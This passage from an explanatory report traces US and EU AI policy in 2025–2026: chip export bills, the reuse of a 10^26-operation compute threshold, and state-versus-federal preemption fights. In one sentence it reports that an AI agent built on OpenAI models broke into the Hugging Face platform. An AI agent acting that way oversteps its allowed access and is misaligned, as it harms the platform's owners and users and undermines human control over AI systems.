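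The bills predate the scandal, so it did not prompt them. In July, more than three months before the scandal, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators were expected to add all three to their defence bill. The administration was loosening controls at the time.

Nvidia defeated one chip bill in 2025, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), the two companies were trying the same approach against other chip bills in September 2026. This time the bills survived the final negotiations with few changes.

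The scandal probably helped because it damaged Nvidia, their most effective opponent. The company could hardly tell Congress that diversion was not a serious problem while lawmakers were investigating one of its largest customers. The Business Times reports that Huang accepted in closed-door questioning on 1 December that some chips had ended up in China. The scandal may also have made Trump more willing to compromise. An advocate of tighter AI rules told Marketplace to expect a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips, but nobody has shown that the two sides made such a deal.

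Other things had changed since 2025. The government had licensed H200 sales to China, and newly released records showed how many chips it had approved. Democrats had won both chambers, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before January. Because so much changed in one year, it is impossible to say how much of the difference in outcome came from the scandal.

The scandal and the earlier controls also partly overlap as explanations. The spying allegation would have caused trouble for Nvidia in any case, but US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible smuggling, which was an offence only because of the controls. The controls therefore made a story about an executive's private life into evidence about a specific law, which Congress had bills ready to tighten.

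Most likely, the three bills took their content from the controls, and the scandal made them easier to pass in 2026. Without the scandal, the bills would still have reached the final negotiations, but Nvidia would have had a much better chance of getting them removed. The new Congress might then have tried again in 2027, perhaps without a defence bill that Trump was as keen to sign.

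## Why did the same computing threshold appear in one AI law after another?

The US Commerce Department has changed its definition of a controlled chip several times since 2022, but American rules for AI models have repeatedly used the same computing threshold. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump withdrew the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same number into law.

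### A temporary number

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mainly concerned "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company could hardly be sure that a model met this definition until it had built and tested it.

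The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of safety tests.

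Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He could therefore impose the duty without a vote in Congress, and Trump could remove it the same way. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had proposed permanent rules in September 2024 but never completed them, so the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold was still temporary when the order ended.

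| Text | Purpose | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | National defence and security | "greater than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations" (10<sup>23</sup> for biological data) | Report plans, security and test results to the government | Withdrawn in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Limiting "systemic risk" from general-purpose models | More than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
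| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Preventing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Same words as the order, plus a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut models down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Transparency about catastrophic risks | Same words as the order | Publish safety information; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
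| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Transparency about catastrophic risks | Same words as the order | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Which models cross the line?

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

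Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The table compares this model with two invented ones.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10<sup>25</sup> (EU)? | Above 10<sup>26</sup> (US texts)? |
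|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, its total would fall to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both thresholds. A model's advertised parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to whether the law covers it.

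### Did California copy the number?

The shared threshold is weak evidence that one law copied another. When California's legislature began to consider SB 1047 in early 2024, training the largest models had taken about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anyone who wanted a round number just above that could have chosen 10<sup>26</sup> independently.

In this case, however, there is a written record. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis prepared for an April hearing, notes that the bill "uses the same threshold" as Biden's reporting rule. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, also defended the number on its merits. He argued that existing models showed warning signs but not yet hazardous capabilities, so it was prudent to start testing when developers went beyond 10<sup>26</sup>.

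The definition of a computing cluster in SB 1047 is further evidence that the bill's text was drawn from Biden's order. The order covered machines in a single data centre that were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" and had a capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. (At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under 12 days.) SB 1047 dropped only the single-data-centre condition and kept the odd phrase and both numbers, a match that two drafters working separately would almost never produce.

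The state texts copied only part of the order. None included its lower threshold for models trained on biological data, though this was the order's only attempt to cover small models with a dangerous speciality.

The EU's choice looks more independent. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden's order, so they may have had it in mind. But they chose a threshold ten times lower and gave it a different legal role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that 10<sup>25</sup> is only the EU's default test for systemic risk. Regulators can also consider a model's test results, number of users and other criteria, and a scientific panel can alert them to risky models below the threshold.

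California's legislators knew about the EU threshold. A June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, calls it "comparable", but the committee left the bill's own threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

### A veto that changed the duties but kept the number

SB 1047 would have made developers write a safety plan before training a covered model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

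Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting in part to its threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also asked three academics to lead an expert report on how the state should govern AI.

In their June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues found both advantages and drawbacks to using training compute as a threshold. Developers can estimate it in advance, there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. But it is a poor indicator of how people will use a model, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. They conclude that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and may work best as an easy first filter for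 finding models that need closer scrutiny.

Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, in July. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* connects the rewrite to the expert report's emphasis on transparency. The text that Newsom signed in September, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to the report in its opening findings. The law requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down or pass an audit.

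The veto and the report clearly influenced these duties but had much less influence on the threshold, since SB 53 still defines a frontier model by 10<sup>26</sup> operations alone. Newsom may have minded the threshold less when the duties attached to it were lighter.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill combined the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold with a second test, that the computing cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 had used the same two tests, so New York's drafters probably knew the vetoed Californian bill.

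The bill also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs to give it similar abilities. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the threshold for these models at $5 million in computing costs.

City & State New York (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed amendments that completely rewrote the bill, which legislators at first could not accept. She signed the bill in December after they agreed to revise it, and she signed the revisions in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revisions as aligning the act with California's SB 53. The definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches SB 53's almost word for word, and the clause on distillation is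 gone.

Matching California made New York's law weaker in other ways too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. But the law is still stricter than California's in some ways. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the revisions now require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office.

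California's SB 53 may have made New York's law less strict, because it gave Governor Hochul a respectable alternative to the legislature's text. But the industry was pressing her to weaken the bill, and she might have found another way to do so if SB 53 had not existed.

### Why did the number outlive the order?

Trump could cancel the reporting duty, but any legislature could still reuse the definition. By January 2025 the definition had also appeared in SB 1047, so later drafters had at least two texts to copy from. Copying is the best-supported explanation because the wording is nearly identical.

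Copying a threshold also saves work, because a drafter who invents a new one has to justify it. No legislator seems to have given this reason for using 10<sup>26</sup>. The Senate Judiciary Committee praised the efficiencies of sharing definitions with other governments, but it was discussing the definition of artificial intelligence, not the compute threshold.

Companies' wish for matching rules explains much of why New York used the same threshold as California. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes to the bill followed pressure from the technology industry, and quotes Hochul saying that the law created "a unified benchmark" with California. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, welcomed the alignment in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a way to reduce "patchwork policy". The wish for matching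 rules cannot explain why California originally chose the threshold. In 2024 a coalition of industry associations criticized it, arguing that it would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones.

Some people also worked on more than one of the texts. Wiener wrote both Californian bills, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* lists two sponsors that had sponsored SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode. This helps explain why the definition survived the veto.

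The evidence suggests that shared expert advisers did not simply carry the threshold from one government to the next. Rishi Bommasani and Yoshua Bengio both helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the Californian report, and Bengio was one of its reviewers, but that report advised against relying on compute alone.

The governments also had the same practical problem. They wanted duties to begin before or during training, when a developer knows how much compute it plans to use but not how dangerous the model will be. California might well have chosen a compute threshold, as the EU did, even if Biden had never issued his order. But it would have been less likely to choose exactly 10<sup>26</sup>, and very unlikely to use the same wording. The order's clearest effect was therefore on the number and wording in the state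 laws. It is much harder to show that the order made those laws more likely to pass.

### What the threshold leaves out

A law based on training compute can miss a model that becomes dangerous through a small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning. In the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned model unless someone else had used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to fine-tune it. The Assembly committee's analysis questioned whether any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures showing that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the leaked figure for GPT-4.

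Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model can often do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer, and Bommasani and colleagues note that developers are shifting computing power from training to use. A developer can therefore improve a model's performance without adding to the total that the law counts. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), but not the computation used to answer questions.

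Legislators could have addressed these gaps by testing what models can do. An early version of SB 1047 came close to this, because it also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. Legislators had removed that clause by June. They instead added financial tests, which narrowed the law.

SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have narrowed the bill's coverage further as computing got cheaper. At a dollar per 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs $100 million. If the price fell to 50 cents, the same run would cost $50 million, and the bill would cover only models trained with more than 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

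SB 53 uses company revenue to decide which frontier developers face extra requirements. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid burdening smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Any developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report critical incidents. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

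Bommasani and colleagues had warned against ordinary measures of company size, partly because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. Combining revenue with compute avoids another problem they raised, that a size test alone would catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. But a new company with plenty of investment and little revenue could train a model far above 10<sup>26</sup> and still have only the lighter duties.

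The threshold has also become harder to change. Biden's order let the Commerce Department update it, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency do so from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that later amendments replaced it with yearly recommendations. California's Department of Technology must send the first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Under the law, the department must follow any definition in a federal law or regulation that suits the act's purposes, so a new federal threshold could spread to California much as the old one did.

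## When do AI laws provoke attempts to undo them?

While New York was copying California's definition of a frontier model, technology companies and the White House were trying to stop states from enforcing most AI laws. In the EU, legislators postponed a large part of the AI Act six days before it was due to take effect. Both reactions look like self-undermining feedback, in which a policy erodes its own support. But many of the rules had not yet taken effect, so opponents were reacting more to expected costs than to costs they had already paid.

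### From a ten-year freeze to a federal minimum

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes, so Republicans could have passed the moratorium without Democrats and without offering any federal rules in exchange.

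However, Republicans disagreed among themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Ted Cruz reached a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*). The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

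The 99–1 margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis voted against removing it, so even Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it. Once the deal had failed, its supporters had little to gain from losing in public. The vote shows that a long freeze with no federal rules could not pass, but not that 99 senators opposed preemption in general.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC objected to the order on these grounds, and later to a Federal Trade Commission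 proposal to treat laws like Colorado's as already preempted where they conflict with federal rules.

By mid-2026, supporters of preemption in Congress were offering federal rules in exchange, and each proposal would have displaced less state law than the one before.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most laws regulating AI | 10 years | None |
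| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | "New substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic risk: transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry date | Similar duties in tiers, plus emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026, summary only) | Laws on these subjects that are weaker than the federal rules | Full text not published | More incident reporting and audits |

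Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Broadband Breakfast reports that the transparency and audit duties and the freeze on state laws would all have expired after three years.

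*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, separates the laws that the draft would "federalize", including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, from those it would preempt, such as California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft itself made no such distinction, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out. However, Congress would replace only the laws in the first group with similar federal duties.

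The draft might also have displaced laws that do not mention development. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court took this approach when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Similarly, a court might treat a child-safety law for chatbots as a rule about development if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model.

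Bullock is more concerned about laws that states have not written yet. A freeze starting in 2026 would cover most of 2027 to 2029, when more capable models might create support for rules that no state would pass today. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze.

### How the draft became the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is an updated version of the June draft's "Commerce-focused portions", according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Saxena reports that the sponsors divided the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Most of the research and technology bills went to the Science Committee, and the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

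The sponsors collected comments for seven weeks between the two versions. They narrowed the preemption clause to the kinds of catastrophic-risk rules that the Act contains, and explicitly preserved state laws that protect minors. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because of its preemption clause, then supported the Act.

But the three-year limit also disappeared, so the Act's preemption would be narrower but permanent. Some critics seem to have missed the change. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 1 December the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year provision in the Act.

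It is also unclear which existing laws the clause would displace. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) says no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations", but the section does not define "new". A court could take "new" to mean duties created after the Act, or any duty that goes beyond it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the broader reading, because it names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind of statute the clause targets.

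The Act copies the state laws' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but partly closes the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded developers with little revenue. It would count a frontier developer as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI.

It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The clause would limit the government as well as developers, because this would be the only legal way for the federal government to restrict a model on those grounds. In June 2026 the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

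On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set minimum federal standards and let states keep rules that protect the public more. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

A federal floor is simple to apply when two laws differ in one respect. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, it would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. But if a state had a two-day deadline that covered half as many kinds of incident as the federal law, someone would have to decide which law was more protective, and companies might face years of lawsuits about it.

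### Did the push for preemption put safety rules on the agenda?

A bipartisan bill for mandatory audits followed within a year of a campaign to stop states from regulating AI, and there is fairly good evidence that the campaign contributed to it. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in exchange. Bullock reports that Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. Because an ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, he had to offer something Democrats wanted, and safety rules were an obvious choice.

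Trahan, by contrast, said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had persuaded her to support the bill. The draft's content came from the state laws it would have displaced. Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos's abilities were the problem, California's law provided the proposal, and the wish for preemption gave a Republican a reason to negotiate.

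The preemption campaign had less influence on other federal safety proposals. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licensing in 2023. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the Homeland Security Department order dangerous AI systems shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), they did so two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

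Congress would therefore probably have discussed some safety rules in 2026 even without the preemption campaign. The campaign had a clearer effect on the form of those rules, by linking them to whether state laws would be preempted, and it probably brought them Republican sponsors sooner. That link may already be weakening, because Democrats will control both chambers from January and Trahan has less need to offer preemption to get a hearing. A bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

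The campaign has so far gone badly for those who wanted a freeze with no duties attached. The bill that came closest to their goal now includes audits, and its latest version would protect stricter state laws. The campaign has changed what Congress is considering but not yet federal law, since Congress has not passed the bill.

### Colorado's law changed before it began

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI and discrimination in May 2024. It required developers, and businesses that used AI for important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses would also have had to assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

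Colorado's legislators could not agree on changes to the state's AI law, so in August 2025 they postponed its start to the end of June 2026. In December, President Trump's executive order criticised the law by name. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the law in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

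Local businesses and Governor Polis would probably have got some of what they wanted even without Trump's order and the lawsuits. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the law, and legislators had already postponed it when Trump issued his order four months later. The order and the lawsuits may still have contributed to this retreat by strengthening the case for a weaker law or hurrying legislators.

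The new law may not satisfy those who want national rules. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have preempted it too.

### Why did the EU regulate AI as a product?

In the United States, the fear of conflicting state laws became an argument against regulating AI, while a similar fear gave the EU its legal basis for regulating it.

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power over AI. The AI Act is therefore based mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between its members. The European Commission argued in 2021 that separate national rules on AI would divide the EU's single market. The EU's power over data protection is the legal basis for some of the Act's limits on how police use biometric systems. The Act does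 not apply to military or national security uses, and the treaties leave national security to member states.

For high-risk systems, the Commission adapted a method that the EU had used since the 1980s for products such as toys, lifts and machinery. It works in four steps:

1. The law sets general requirements, such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.
2. European standards bodies turn these into detailed technical standards.
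3. A manufacturer that follows the standards gets a legal presumption that its product complies.
4. The manufacturer marks the product as compliant and can sell it anywhere in the EU.

This method suits a lift, because engineers can test the brakes before anyone rides in it, but it is less suited to hiring software, whose effects depend on who applies and how an employer uses the scores. The Commission's original proposal put most duties on the companies that make AI systems and gave people harmed by a system no right to complain. The European Parliament later secured rights to complain to a regulator and to receive an explanation of some decisions.

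Product rules also depend on what a product is for, so the 2021 proposal hardly covered general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added a separate chapter for them, which includes the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Harmonisation can also prevent stricter national laws. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the Act might stop countries from regulating AI systems on which it imposed few duties. The EU had thus accepted, with little public argument, a limit on national laws similar to the federal limit that many American states are fighting.

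### The Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone both as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

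The simplest explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The Commission had asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Without the standards, companies would have had to decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant, and risk penalties if a regulator disagreed. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the new dates, as one would expect if late standards were its main concern. Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates. The delay also left in place the bans that had applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models, neither of which needed these standards.

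Outside pressure also contributed. The Trump administration had been criticising European technology rules since February 2025, and in July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson said that month that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later. The standards were already overdue in July, so the delay alone does not explain why the Commission changed its mind. It also cannot explain why the Commission proposed to extend some concessions for small firms to larger ones, and to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

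The case for self-undermining feedback is weaker, at least if it means that people turned against the high-risk rules after living with them, because nobody had lived with them yet. Companies had spent money preparing, and some had told politicians about it, so the law helped to organise its opponents. But there is little sign that the public wanted less regulation, as the thermostatic model would predict if the Act had gone further than voters liked.

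These explanations overlap, because the choice of product-safety law made the delay more likely. It left the details to technical committees, which then had to define acceptable bias and human oversight. Those questions are partly political, and committees writing standards for lifts never had to settle anything similar. Fewer but more exact duties could have taken effect without waiting for the committees. Without the industry campaign, the EU would probably still have postponed some duties in 2026, but perhaps for less time and with fewer other concessions.

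### How a bill to weaken a law added a ban

The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in one respect. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. In response, Parliament and the member governments added a ban to the Commission's proposal. It covers "nudification" apps, which use AI to produce fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect in December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

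The scandal gave legislators a problem to address while the Omnibus happened to be open for amendment. The Omnibus also had a deadline, because the high-risk duties would have begun in August if legislators had not agreed by then. Supporters of a ban could therefore attach it to a bill that governments and industry badly wanted to pass, much as American lawmakers have been trying to attach chip controls to the defence bill.

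The EU might have banned these apps anyway, because the Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year and the scandal would have come up. But a separate proposal would have taken longer, so the attempt to weaken the Act probably brought the ban forward.

### Is the complaint about conflicting rules or about any rules?

The best argument against state laws on AI development is that they can affect people in other states who had no vote on them. A company usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a Californian rule about training also affects customers in Texas. If several states regulate training, the strictest rule on each point can become the national one although no national body chose it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made a related case to a House subcommittee, urging Congress to set a national framework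 quickly and to stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy.

State laws can also conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can keep to do so. He argued that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states.

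The numbers in this debate should be treated with more caution. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 (about 12%). State rules differ even less for the most powerful models, because the transparency duties in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical.

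Critics see an organised campaign against regulation itself. Their strongest evidence is the 2025 moratorium, which would have produced uniformity mainly by leaving companies with no rules to follow. Investors and executives from the AI industry also put more than $100 million into a political group, Leading the Future, whose first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In May 2026, the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

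Opposition to a Utah bill is harder to explain as a concern about conflicting rules. Fiefia's HB 286 used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as California and asked for similar safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. The bill differed from California's rules by adding child protection plans and a right for whistleblowers to sue, and the White House's motives may differ from the industry's.

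Offering companies a single strict national law is one way to tell the two complaints apart. Companies that mainly want uniform rules should accept it, and those that oppose regulation should not. The FRONTIER Act as introduced came close to such an offer. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. The CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the Act, but its absence is only weak evidence that it opposed it. The November version is a poorer test, because companies could reject it either for being strict or for leaving state laws in place.

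### Which provisions survived?

| Provision | Who has to comply | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination | Developers and many ordinary businesses | Postponed, then replaced before it began |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI in many industries | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Model developers, with extra duties for the largest models | Began on time in August 2025 |
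| EU list of banned practices | Anyone who sells or uses such systems | Began on time; extended to nudification |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | In force; copied by bills that would displace it |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of any size | In force; the June draft would have displaced it |
| Utah's HB 286 | Frontier developers | Failed after White House opposition |

The two laws that legislators postponed covered businesses in many industries and left many details to be settled later. Their main duties were also due to begin long after adoption, which gave opponents time to organise and let legislators change the rules before anyone was using the protections. Most of the provisions that survived were narrower or easier to understand. SB 53 also required frontier developers to publish a safety plan, which several of them already did voluntarily.

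Laws that protect children also seem less likely to provoke attempts to undo them. The December order directed officials not to propose preempting state child safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act exempts them. Politicians who generally want less regulation may not want to defend an app that makes fake nude images of schoolchildren.

Each of these patterns has an exception. HB 286 covered only frontier developers and included protections for children, but it failed. SB 1047 also targeted a few large developers, but Newsom vetoed it. AB 2013 requires only a summary and was already in force, yet the June draft would have displaced it. The party in power may matter more than the design of a law, since a letter from a Republican White House probably has more influence in Utah than in California.

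Seven provisions from four governments are too few to separate these explanations, especially since Utah's bill resembled California's law. The two postponed laws were both broad, vague, slow to start and concerned with discrimination, so nobody can tell which of these features made them vulnerable. The EU's high-risk duties could also still begin as planned in December 2027, which would make the delay look more like a late start than the beginning of a retreat.

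## Can the effects on later regulation be predicted?

A law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents could make stricter rules more or less likely. So far, nobody seems to have shown that they can reliably predict the direction of such an effect for AI laws, which rule will follow, or when. Researchers have had some success with easier questions, such as whether an existing bill will pass and whom it would help or harm. Dates are the hardest to predict, except where an election or an expiring law sets them in advance.

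### The record of expert forecasters

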